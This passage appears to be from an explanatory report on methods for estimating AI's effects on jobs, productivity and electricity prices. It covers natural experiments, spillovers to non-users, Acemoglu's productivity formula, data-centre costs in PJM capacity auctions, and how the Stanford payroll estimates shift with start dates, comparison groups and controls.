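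Some adopters also have no good match. In the March version, 23 percent of eligible adopters dropped out for this reason, so the estimate does not apply to them. A giant software company, for example, may have no equivalent that doesn't use AI, yet AI may have changed such companies the most.

### When access changes for outside reasons

A better solution is to find people who gained or lost access to AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The petition website Change.org introduced an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used the delay to compare petitions from the four countries. To avoid selection bias, it compared everyone who had access, including those who never used the tool, with everyone who did not.

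Access to the tool lengthened the typical petition by about 54 words, or 49 percent, and made petitions 23 percent more similar to one another on a standard measure. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to be better and more persuasive. Yet the share that attracted a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. There is no evidence that the tool helped petitions succeed.

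People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority banned it on 31 March 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the authority acted on privacy grounds and without warning, so neither the economy nor lobbying by threatened professions explains the timing.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed over 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, less experienced Italians were about 10 percent more likely to produce something and the quality of their work rose, possibly because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically,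 though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs.

These results are fragile. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the study, used about 8,000 professional users and found that Italian output fell by around 50 percent for two days and then recovered. Programmers could also get around the ban with a virtual private network or switch to AI tools that remained legal. A few days without a chatbot are also a poor guide to a world that never had one, because people there would have kept their old tools and habits.

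Bertomeu and colleagues looked at share prices instead. WashU's summary of their work, *A cautionary tale* (2023), reports that the ban harmed Italian firms' productivity and affected investors' behavior. But share prices reflect expected profits. A firm could lose value because the ban made its staff less productive or because it could no longer replace them with AI, and these two explanations have opposite implications for workers.

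Effects on pay appear sooner in freelance marketplaces, because clients can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers on Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release. Those in the most affected occupations won about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less, relative to other freelancers. *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff and colleagues, 2025) found that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell 20 to 50 percent below its expected level, while demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

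ChatGPT became available to every occupation at once, so these studies have to compare more exposed work with less exposed work, which brings back the problems of exposure scores. However, they capture a harm that comparing users with non-users could mistake for a benefit. A translator may lose work because her clients use AI, even if she doesn't use it herself. If translators who use AI keep more of their clients, comparing them with those who don't makes AI look good for translators, even when all of them have lost income.

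### Harm to people who never use AI

Randomly assigning access to AI removes selection bias. This works well for questions about the users themselves, such as how much faster they write or whether they learn less, but it can miss harm to everyone else.

Suppose a town has 1,000 copywriters, half of them at agencies that a researcher randomly chooses to receive AI. Each copywriter completes one order a week without AI and one and a half with it. Customers still want 1,000 orders a week, but the agencies with AI cut their prices and win 600 of them.

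| | Copywriters before | Orders after | Copywriters after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with AI | 500 | 600 | 400 |
| Agencies without AI | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

Both groups lose 100 copywriters, so the relative effect is zero and the experiment shows no effect of AI on employment. But AI has eliminated 200 jobs in total, half of them at agencies that never used it.

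Comparing users with non-users can also leave out job applicants. A company might give a chatbot to a random half of its support staff and find that they handle more calls, as a well-known study of a gradual rollout did. If the company then hires fewer people, the experiment leaves out the applicants it would otherwise have hired. The Danish survey has a similar gap, because everyone it sampled already had a job in one of the eleven occupations. The workplace records would show reduced hiring at employers that encourage chatbots, but only if other employers kept hiring normally. If firms everywhere hired less because they expected AI to improve, the comparison would again show no difference.

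Humlum and Vestergaard call this problem the "missing intercept" and offer several reasons to think it is small in Denmark. One is that 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings, though workers may not know why they did not get a raise. Another comes from a labour market model in which adopters affect other firms only if their own employment or pay changes. They found no such change and infer that the effect on others is negligible. But they measured adopters' employment relative to that of other firms, and this comparison also shows no change in the copywriting example.

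Their strongest evidence is that the eleven occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20 percent. That share would have dropped below 17 percent if the occupations had lost a fifth of their work, as the copywriters did, while other occupations stayed the same. This makes a large hidden loss unlikely, unless the eleven occupations would otherwise have grown quickly. A loss confined to beginners could still go unnoticed, because they do only a small part of the work.

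An experiment could capture the effects on rivals and rejected applicants by giving AI to whole towns instead of individual agencies, then comparing total employment in towns with and without it. This would work fairly well for receptionists, whose employers mostly need them on site, but badly for copywriters, because agencies in towns with AI could take orders from customers in towns without it.

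## The case for modelling a world without AI

If AI reaches every town, no town shows what copywriting would be like without it. Comparisons can then show who lost more, but not the total loss. To estimate that total, researchers need a model, which is a set of equations describing how the outcome depends on AI and on everything else that affects it.

The other methods also rely on models, though often unstated ones. A modeller has to write her assumptions down, so critics can change one and see how the answer changes. Models can also estimate the effects of things that haven't happened yet, such as the opening of data centres that companies have planned but not built.

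### From a scenario to an estimate

A scenario baseline is a modelled path of the world without AI, or with less of it, built from stated assumptions. The researcher then adds AI, runs the model again with the other assumptions unchanged, and reports the difference. She can also start from the world as it is and take AI out.

Suppose every agency in the invented town uses AI, and its 900 copywriters each complete 1.5 orders a week, or 1,350 in total. A very simple model is

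copywriters needed = orders per week / orders each copywriter completes

Without AI, each copywriter would complete one order a week. But copy would cost more, so customers would probably buy less of it, and the researcher has to assume how much less.

| Orders per week without AI | Copywriters without AI | Effect of AI on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | 1,350 | −450 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −100 |
| 850 | 850 | +50 |

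Researchers can use the model even when AI has affected every town, but they need a good estimate of how customers respond to prices. Without one, they can't even tell whether AI destroyed jobs or created them.

### The fraction of attributable risk

Climate researchers have the same problem, because there is no second Earth without greenhouse gas emissions. They run climate models many times with human emissions and many times without, and count how often an extreme event occurs in each set of runs. If its probability is P1 with emissions and P0 without them, then

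fraction of attributable risk = 1 − P0 / P1

Suppose a heatwave of a certain severity has a 1 percent chance in any year without emissions and a 4 percent chance with them. The fraction is 1 − 0.01 / 0.04, or 0.75. Over a long period, three in four such heatwaves would not have happened without the emissions. This doesn't mean emissions supplied three quarters of the heat in any one of them. The fraction is also sensitive to P0, the chance without emissions, which nobody can observe. If the true P0 is 2 percent, the fraction falls to 0.5.

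The same formula could help with job losses that have several possible causes. If a model puts an illustrator's chance of dismissal in a given year at 5 percent with AI and 4 percent without it, the fraction is 0.2. About 20 of every 100 such dismissals would not have happened that year without AI, though the model can't identify which 20. A court could use the figure to divide responsibility when it can't establish what caused each dismissal.

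Climate researchers base their models on physical laws that are the same with or without emissions, and they can test the models against more than a century of temperature records. Economists have no equally stable laws of hiring and only a few years of data on chatbots.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known economic model of AI is simple enough to work through by hand. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that

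productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks

The baseline is the path productivity would have followed without AI. Acemoglu doesn't need to forecast that path, because the formula gives only the difference from it.

He takes the share of tasks exposed to AI, about 20 percent, from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. He then assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of the economy. Experiments with early chatbots suggested an average saving in labour costs of about 27 percent. Since labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, the overall saving is about 14.4 percent. The result is

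0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check.

The 23 percent figure is the most doubtful input. It comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how much visual work firms could profitably automate. A language model that many firms can rent needs much less custom investment than a vision system built for one factory. If firms found it profitable to automate half the exposed tasks instead, the gain would more than double, to 1.4 percent.

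The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with different inputs. According to the summary in Fruits and Stout's *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), AI affects about 10 percent of American GDP in the short run and 15 percent after two decades, while labour-cost savings start at 25 percent and could reach 40 percent. The last two rows below put these inputs into Acemoglu's formula, using his value for labour's share of costs.

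| Inputs | Share of economy affected | Overall cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Acemoglu, with half of exposed tasks automated | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| Penn Wharton, short run | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| Penn Wharton, after two decades | 15% | 21% | 3.2% |

Fruits and Stout cite a 2023 forecast by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs that AI would raise annual global GDP by 7 percent over ten years, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. GDP usually rises by more than productivity, because firms invest more when returns are higher, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Fruits and Stout conclude that the forecasts differ less in their data than in their assumptions, such as how quickly firms adopt AI and whether they reorganise work around it.

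*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. If AI speeds up research, for example, it could create new products and methods, and a formula that counts only savings on existing tasks would miss nearly all of their value. This is a strong objection to treating 0.66 percent as a forecast of everything AI will do, but a weaker one to using it as an estimate of what chatbots like those in the experiments would add by cutting the cost of current work. AI systems are now far more capable than those chatbots were, so even the narrower estimate is probably too low.

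AI could do substantial harm even if it raised productivity only slightly. Suppose an AI system does a clerk's job for 1 percent less than the clerk's wage. Productivity barely rises, but the clerk still loses the job. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo take this possibility seriously in their work on automation and wages.

Many economic models also leave out harm that occurs during the transition. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after it has fully adjusted. In reality, people who lose their jobs may spend months out of work or lack the skills for the available vacancies, and wages may adjust slowly. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow introduced in 1956, assumes that everyone has a job, so it cannot be used to test whether a technology such as AI causes unemployment.

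### Data centres and the price of electricity

Modelling is more convincing when the rules of the system are written down, as they are in an electricity auction. PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale power market in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia. It also holds auctions for capacity, in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity. Every accepted plant in an area receives the same price.

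A small increase in demand can therefore cost a lot. Suppose PJM needs 100 units of capacity and the most expensive one it has to accept costs $50. It pays $50 for all 100, or $5,000. If data centres require another 10 units, and the owners of those units ask for $80 each, PJM pays $80 for all 110, or $8,800. Only $800 of the increase pays for the additional capacity. The other $3,000 goes to plants that would have been available anyway.

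The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that capacity in PJM cost $28.92 per megawatt-day in the auction for 2024/25, $269.92 in the next auction and $325 in the latest, for 2028/29. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much of the cost is due to data centres by removing their demand from the forecast and recalculating each auction.

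Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), a presentation from July, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion to data centres. The cost without them would have been $10.1 billion, so their share is

1 − 10.1 / 16.4 = 0.38

Across the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion to data centres, or 46 percent of total costs. Data centres made up only about 13 percent of forecast peak demand. The 46 percent share has the same form as the fraction of attributable risk, with costs in place of probabilities.

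| Delivery year | Data-centre demand in the forecast (megawatts) | Total cost ($ billion) | Cost without data centres ($ billion) | Attributed to data centres ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 6.3 |

These are not the amounts that households paid, because some electricity suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price. But capacity costs do affect the overall price of wholesale power. According to Monitoring Analytics, that price averaged $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 and would have been $103.40 without data centres' effect on the auctions. In late August, Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, put data centres' share at 9 percent of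 the $56.7 billion spent so far that year.

A comparison with the year before would suggest a much larger effect, because the wholesale price rose by $38 from $76.16 in the first half of 2025. Most of that increase came from the cost of energy, which was highest in January, so winter weather probably contributed. But the monitor's $11 covers only capacity, and its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that data centres have also raised energy and transmission costs.

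### What the recalculation holds constant

The cost attributed to data centres fell by about a third over the four auctions, even though their forecast demand nearly tripled. The main reason is probably the price cap that PJM introduced from the second auction, after prices jumped. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand can't raise it. The same rules set a minimum price of about $175, which limits how far the modelled price can fall when the monitor removes data centres.

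PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) recalculates the latest auction without the cap and the minimum, which raises the cost to $29.7 billion. If the auction would still have cost $10.1 billion without data centres, they account for $19.6 billion of this uncapped cost, about three times the monitor's figure. PJM warns that it doesn't know how power plants would have changed their offers without the limits, but the calculation suggests that the cap hid much of data centres' effect on the market.

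Because of the cap, the result also depends on how many data centres the modeller removes. In the latest auction, PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its capacity target. If one company had cancelled a 500-megawatt data centre, PJM would still have been short and the price would have stayed at $325. Every company could truthfully say that cancelling its own data centre would not have lowered the price, yet removing all of them saves $6.3 billion. The illustrator example has the same problem, but with two causes instead of many.

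It also complicates the step from data centres to AI. Data centres store files, stream films and run ordinary business software, so a world without AI would still have many of them. If AI accounted for 6,000 megawatts of the forecast, removing only AI would still leave the auction short and the price at the cap, so AI's share of the cost would be zero. AI probably accounts for much more than that, since over three quarters of the forecast data-centre demand is growth over current use. Still, the $6.3 billion is an estimate for data centres, so it would be wrong to quote it as the cost of AI.

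The monitor's recalculation also keeps the offers that power plant owners actually made, which is reasonable for a single auction but less so for several years. If prices had stayed near $29, owners would probably have closed more old plants and built fewer new ones, and the price would eventually have risen even without data centres. The monitor, quoted in RTO Insider, accepts that supply might eventually have become tight, but says this would have happened slowly enough for the market to respond. The estimates are therefore best read as the cost of demand arriving so quickly.

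PJM has criticised the monitor's choice of baselines before. In response to the monitor's analysis of the 2025/26 auction, PJM (2024) calculated that the monitor's earlier recommendations would have raised the cost from $14.7 billion to $20.8 billion. This undermines the monitor's claim that it always knew how to keep costs down, but it doesn't affect the data-centre estimate, which changes demand and keeps the auction rules the same.

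*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) offers a rival explanation that puts more blame on PJM. The three rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data about the AI industry. Its clients may welcome the conclusion, but that doesn't make it wrong.

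Both explanations could be right, because costs attributed to different causes can overlap. Suppose capacity would cost $100 with neither data centres nor modelling errors, $120 with either one alone and $300 with both. When both are present, removing either one saves $180. The two savings add up to $360, although the cost rose by only $200. Adding the $12 billion to the monitor's figure would therefore be a mistake, as would subtracting it and calling the remainder the true cost of data centres.

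### Why growing demand can also lower prices

Other research has found that growing demand can make electricity cheaper. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared US states between 2019 and 2024, and found that where demand grew faster, average retail prices tended to fall relative to those in other states. This is probably because much of an electricity bill pays for poles, wires and other equipment whose cost hardly depends on how much power people use.

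Suppose a utility spends $600 million a year on its network and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. The network costs customers 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and power from the wholesale market costs another 5, so the price is 11 cents. A data centre then buys 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If the network has enough spare capacity, its cost falls to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and the price to 10. But if the extra demand also raises the wholesale price from 5 cents to 7, customers pay 12 cents.

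The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. The monitor compares PJM's auctions with the same auctions without data centres, and counts only capacity costs. The Berkeley researchers compare states where demand grew quickly with states where it grew slowly, and count every cost that reaches the bill. Their period also ended before June 2025, when customers began paying the first of the very high capacity prices. From 2019 to 2024, many utilities may have had spare capacity, as in the example where the price falls to 10 cents.

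Comparing states would also miss much of the harm the monitor describes. In the latest auction, the price was $325 everywhere in PJM, so data centres in Virginia raised capacity costs in New Jersey too. Subtracting one state's increase from the other's removes the increase they share. This spillover, like the one between copywriting agencies, is one of the best reasons to model the whole market.

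The average price of electricity can fall without helping households. If households buy 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 12 cents each and a data centre then buys 2 billion at 6 cents, the average price falls from 12 cents to 11, but households still pay 12. To find out whether data centres raise household bills, researchers would need to jointly model wholesale costs, network costs and the rules for dividing those costs among customers.

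### Testing a scenario baseline

A model must reproduce the real world, but doing so is only weak evidence that it is right about a world without AI. In the copywriting example, all three assumptions about customers lead to the correct figure of 900 copywriters with AI. Their results differ only for the world without AI, where there is no data to check them against.

Modellers can instead vary their assumptions and see which ones change the answer. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) is the sixth set of recalculations of a single auction, this time with the price limits that PJM agreed with Pennsylvania's governor. The American Public Power Association describes the seventh set, which covers data centres and considers a rule that would require new ones to bring their own power plants. This baseline is more useful than a world without data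 centres to a regulator who could impose such a rule but couldn't remove them.

Another test is to check the forecasts that went into the model. Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the 2027/28 auction was due to ones that companies had not yet built. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed, and a bad forecast will have caused that harm as much as AI.

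Official forecasts of which occupations will grow have a weak record, and forecasts of data-centre demand may be no better. PJM relies on imprecise estimates from local utilities, according to RTO Insider. The 2025/26 delivery year has ended, so the monitor could recalculate that year's auction using actual data-centre demand. Comparing the result with the original $9.3 billion would show how much of the cost came from forecasting error.

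The dispute over the next auction, which PJM plans to hold on 9 December 2026, is partly about this problem. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reports that the monitor and state consumer advocates want PJM to wait until it has removed data centres from the forecast. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter to PJM, points out that PJM is introducing stricter checks on large new customers for its 2027 forecast, which it usually completes in February. PJM opposes a delay because it would cause disruption and because price limits already protect customers, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

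Acemoglu's forecast is harder to check against results. Fruits and Stout describe a theory by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson in which a major new technology at first leaves measured productivity flat or lowers it, because firms spend time and money reorganising before they benefit. Flat productivity in 2026 would therefore fit both Acemoglu's low estimate and a much higher one. The forecast's inputs are easier to test because, before the decade is over, researchers can measure how many exposed tasks firms have automated and how much they saved. If firms have already automated more than 23 percent of exposed tasks, the estimate is too low, whatever the productivity statistics show.

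When modellers can't tell from the evidence which assumptions are right, they should publish the range of results. For the copywriters, that range runs from 450 jobs lost to 50 gained. A range this wide may disappoint a legislator, but giving only the middle figure of 100 jobs lost would be misleading, because it depends on a guess about what customers would have bought. The range also helps show which research would be most useful, since a good study of how customers respond to the price of copy would narrow it far more than another count of copywriters.

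## How start date, comparison group and controls change the answer

Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish enough detail in their Stanford payroll study to work out a range of estimates by changing one choice at a time. Their main estimate is that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs since November 2022. Other choices applied to the same payroll records give falls ranging from 2 percent to about 30 percentage points.

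### Compared with whom?

The number of young workers in exposed jobs fell by about 11 percent over the period. That is the whole loss only if the number would otherwise have stayed the same. Under every other baseline, it would have grown at the same rate as some comparison group. If that comparison group grew by 10 percent, the shortfall is 1 − 0.89 / 1.10, or about 19 percent.

| Baseline for young workers in exposed jobs | Growth of the baseline | Shortfall |
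|---|---|---|
| Their own number in November 2022 | 0% | 11% |
| All American payroll jobs | 3% | 14% |
| All workers in the payroll sample | 6% | 16% |
| Young workers in less exposed jobs | 10% | 19% |
| Workers aged 35 to 49 in exposed jobs | 10% | 19% |

The last two rows show the same result even though the groups have little in common, so the result doesn't depend on something peculiar to, say, care work. The choice of exposure index also makes little difference here. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12 percent on the main index and by 10 to 13 percent on five others.

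Both of these groups may have gained from AI, though. Experienced workers may have become more valuable, and people who could not find exposed jobs may have taken less exposed ones. Either effect would make the shortfall overstate what young workers lost.

The second possibility leads to double counting. Suppose a town has 500 young copywriters and 500 young care assistants. AI reduces the demand for copywriters, and 50 people who would have written copy become care assistants instead. The town now has 450 copywriters and 550 care assistants, and difference-in-differences gives

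(450 − 500) − (550 − 500) = −100

Only 50 people went into care work instead of copywriting, and none of them is out of work. The formula counts each of them twice, once as a loss to copywriting and once as a gain in care work. This gives a shortfall of 1 − 0.90 / 1.10, or 18 percent, which is almost the Stanford figure, even though total employment in the town has not changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between more and less exposed occupations. But this check covers only people who already have a job. A graduate who wanted to write copy but whose first job is in a care home is not recorded as switching, because they never worked as a copywriter.

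The 19 percent is therefore a relative effect. To estimate the total effect, we would start from the number of all workers aged 22 to 25, exposed or not, which fell by only 1.9 percent. If the baseline is that their employment would have grown by 6 percent, like the sample as a whole, it is about 8 percent below that baseline. But this shortfall includes everything that made these years hard for beginners, such as the general slowdown in hiring, and AI may account for a small part of it.

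Which figure to use depends on the question. A student choosing between accountancy and nursing needs the relative effect, while a finance minister estimating how many more young people will claim benefits needs the total effect. The 19 percent figure is of almost no use for that estimate.

### Compared with when?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues track young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The 2018 version of the payroll sample follows firms present since January of that year, so it shows how exposed jobs were doing before the pandemic. Relative employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when many exposed workers could keep working from home. It has since fallen by about 30 points.

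| Start date | Relative position at the start (2018–2019 = 0) | Change by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 | about −17 points |
| Mid-2020 | +13 | about −30 points |
| November 2022 | about 0 | about −18 points |

Starting in mid-2020 would be a mistake because it would attribute the end of a pandemic boom to AI. An analyst could easily make a milder version of this mistake with the main Stanford sample, which begins in January 2021, by treating the first year of data as normal when it was already partway down from the peak.

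The other two start dates give nearly the same result, and the researchers make a good argument from this. If exposed jobs were only losing their pandemic gains, the fall should have stopped in late 2022, when those gains were gone, but it continued for more than three years.

However, the relative position in November 2022 was at a normal level but still falling. It had dropped 13 points in about 29 months, and at that pace it would have dropped another 19 in the 43 months to June 2026. It actually dropped 18. Two analysts who set their baselines using only data from before ChatGPT can therefore disagree about the whole drop. One who extends the earlier fall finds no effect of AI, while one who draws a line from 2018–2019 to November 2022 gets a flat trend and attributes all 18 points to AI.

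The flat line seems the better guess, because corrections end and the straight projection assumes this one never does. But the agreement between the two start dates shows only that something other than the pandemic boom's reversal had an effect, not that AI did.

The base year can even change the direction of a result. *Class of 2026*, part of a series on young graduates from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, reports that employment in office and administrative support is 7.2 percent lower than in 2019 but 2.9 percent higher than in 2023. Office support is among the work more exposed to AI, so a writer could cite either figure as evidence of its effect on jobs.

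### Education as confounder or channel

The next choice is which controls to include. The table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed.

| Controls | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
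| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Both of these and interest-rate sensitivity | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Of the three controls, only education makes much difference. It removes half of the gap in one sample and more than two thirds in the other. With all three controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant in either sample, but this doesn't show that the gap is zero. In the 2018 sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes both zero and the full original gap.

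The interval is wide because exposure and education are so strongly correlated. Graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. To adjust for education, the regression has to estimate how a graduate job with almost no exposure would have fared, and the data contain no such job.

Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduate jobs did badly. If the pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so that employers found new graduates less well prepared, then education is a confounder, and leaving it out attributes the pandemic's damage to AI. But if graduate jobs did badly because AI is best at the textbook knowledge that universities teach, their weakness is part of AI's effect, and adjusting for education removes that part from the estimate.

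An invented example shows why the employment figures alone can't settle this.

| Type of job | Change in young workers' employment |
|---|---|
| Few graduates, low exposure score | 0% |
| Few graduates, high exposure score | −8% |
| Mostly graduates, low exposure score | −10% |
| Mostly graduates, high exposure score | −18% |

Comparing jobs with the same share of graduates gives an effect of −8 points. The table doesn't show whether disrupted schooling or AI caused the 10-point fall in graduate jobs. If disrupted schooling caused it, −8 is correct. If AI caused it, by doing textbook work that the exposure score doesn't capture, AI's effect on the jobs in the last row is −18 points.

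Calling education a channel is slightly loose, because the researchers use each occupation's share of graduates in 2017, which AI cannot have changed. More precisely, that share may be a second measure of exposure that captures something the first misses. The effect on the estimate is the same either way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures with and without the education control as the two ends of a range, which seems right.

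Comparing graduating classes could narrow that range. If disrupted schooling is the cause, the students of 2020 and 2021 should still be doing badly when they are 30, while later graduates recover. If AI is the cause, each new class should have trouble, and the trouble should grow as AI improves. Researchers could also compare places that closed their schools for a long time with places that soon reopened them.

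A third test compares people who have the same level of education but different exposure to AI. *Graduating into Disruption* does this by scoring college majors for exposure. A shock that hit all graduates equally could not explain a loss confined to the most exposed majors. A slump in particular industries still could, because a computer science degree leads mostly to jobs in one such industry.

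Results are mixed when occupations are grouped by the share of workers with degrees. Where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, young people's employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. Education can hardly explain this split, which is visible up to the age of 30. Where more than 70 percent have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made little difference. That counts against attributing the fall to AI, but only to a limited extent, because nearly all graduate occupations are at least moderately exposed and the comparison is therefore between high and somewhat lower exposure.

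### The dispute over remote work

Controlling for remote work barely changes the Stanford estimate, but it nearly eliminates the apparent effect of AI in another large study. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers who thought they were measuring the effect of AI have mostly been measuring the effect of the move to working from home. Jobs that people can do from home tend to be jobs that AI can help with. When 683 occupations are ranked on each trait, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77.

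They also explain why remote work would hurt beginners in particular. A junior employee takes up some of a senior colleague's time and is worth hiring partly because he will become a senior himself. If remote work makes supervision harder and beginners learn more slowly, juniors cost more and take longer to repay that cost. Firms then hire fewer of them, even if no task has been automated.

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, built mainly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They estimated how the share of hires going to juniors changed between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025 in occupations more exposed to AI, remote work, or both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran nearly the same regression on payroll records. The table gives the change in the junior share, in percentage points, for each standard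 deviation of exposure. The payroll figures compare 2025 with 2019.

| | AI exposure | Remote-work exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler, each alone | −1.34 | −1.69 |
| Lambert and Schindler, both together | −0.41 | −1.42 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, each alone | −1.06 | −0.32 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, both together | −1.52 | +0.59 |

The first two rows follow a simple rule. When a regression leaves out one of two overlapping causes, the cause that remains picks up part of the other's effect:

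estimate alone ≈ own effect + correlation × the other's effect

With a correlation of 0.65, the estimate for AI without controlling for remote work should be −0.41 + 0.65 × (−1.42), or −1.33, which is almost exactly what Lambert and Schindler found. So if their joint estimates are right, about 70 percent of the apparent effect of AI was due to remote work. In the payroll records, estimating the two effects jointly makes the effect of AI larger and reverses the sign for remote work.

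The studies may conflict partly because they define juniors differently. Lambert and Schindler rely on a classification of each position by its title and the worker's history, while the payroll study uses age. A 40-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job is a junior in the first study but not in the second. Differences in the countries covered don't explain the conflict, because remote work also predicts the fall in junior hiring when Lambert and Schindler look at the United States alone.

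The payroll version also has a weakness. In the joint regression, the estimate for AI in 2018, measured against 2019, is −0.59 and statistically significant, though chatbots can't have caused that. Using 2018 as the base year would have reduced AI's estimated effect by 2025 from −1.52 to −0.93 (−1.52 + 0.59), a drop of nearly two fifths.

Lambert and Schindler's best evidence, which doesn't depend on exposure scores, compares firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with other firms whose mix of occupations was similarly exposed to both AI and remote work. The junior share of hires and the share of advertisements asking for three years' experience or less both fell by about 1 percentage point more at the firms that offered remote work. Remote work therefore probably caused some of the decline in junior hiring.

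The effect of remote work is hard to separate from that of AI, because firms that adopted remote work may also have adopted AI sooner, as research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable measure of which firms used AI, so their estimate for remote work may include some of AI's effect.

The timing does not clearly favour remote work either. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT, which leads him to suspect remote work. Lambert and Schindler date the sharp fall to late 2022, but people started working from home in 2020, so their remote-work explanation needs a delay of two years or more. They suggest that emergency arrangements only gradually became permanent, which is plausible but would fit a fall at many other dates.

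The effects of AI and remote work may also depend on each other. In the Forked Lightning essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read. If that is right, AI might have done little harm without remote work, and remote work less harm without AI. There would then be no single answer to how much of the loss each caused, as with the electricity costs that data centres and modelling errors produced together.

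### Payrolls against the Census survey

The source of the data matters at least as much as how it is analysed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the payroll records but by only 2.2 points in the survey. The survey's confidence interval runs from −5.5 to +1.1, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

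The sources agree in some industries and contradict each other in others:

| Sector | Payroll records (points) | Census survey (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
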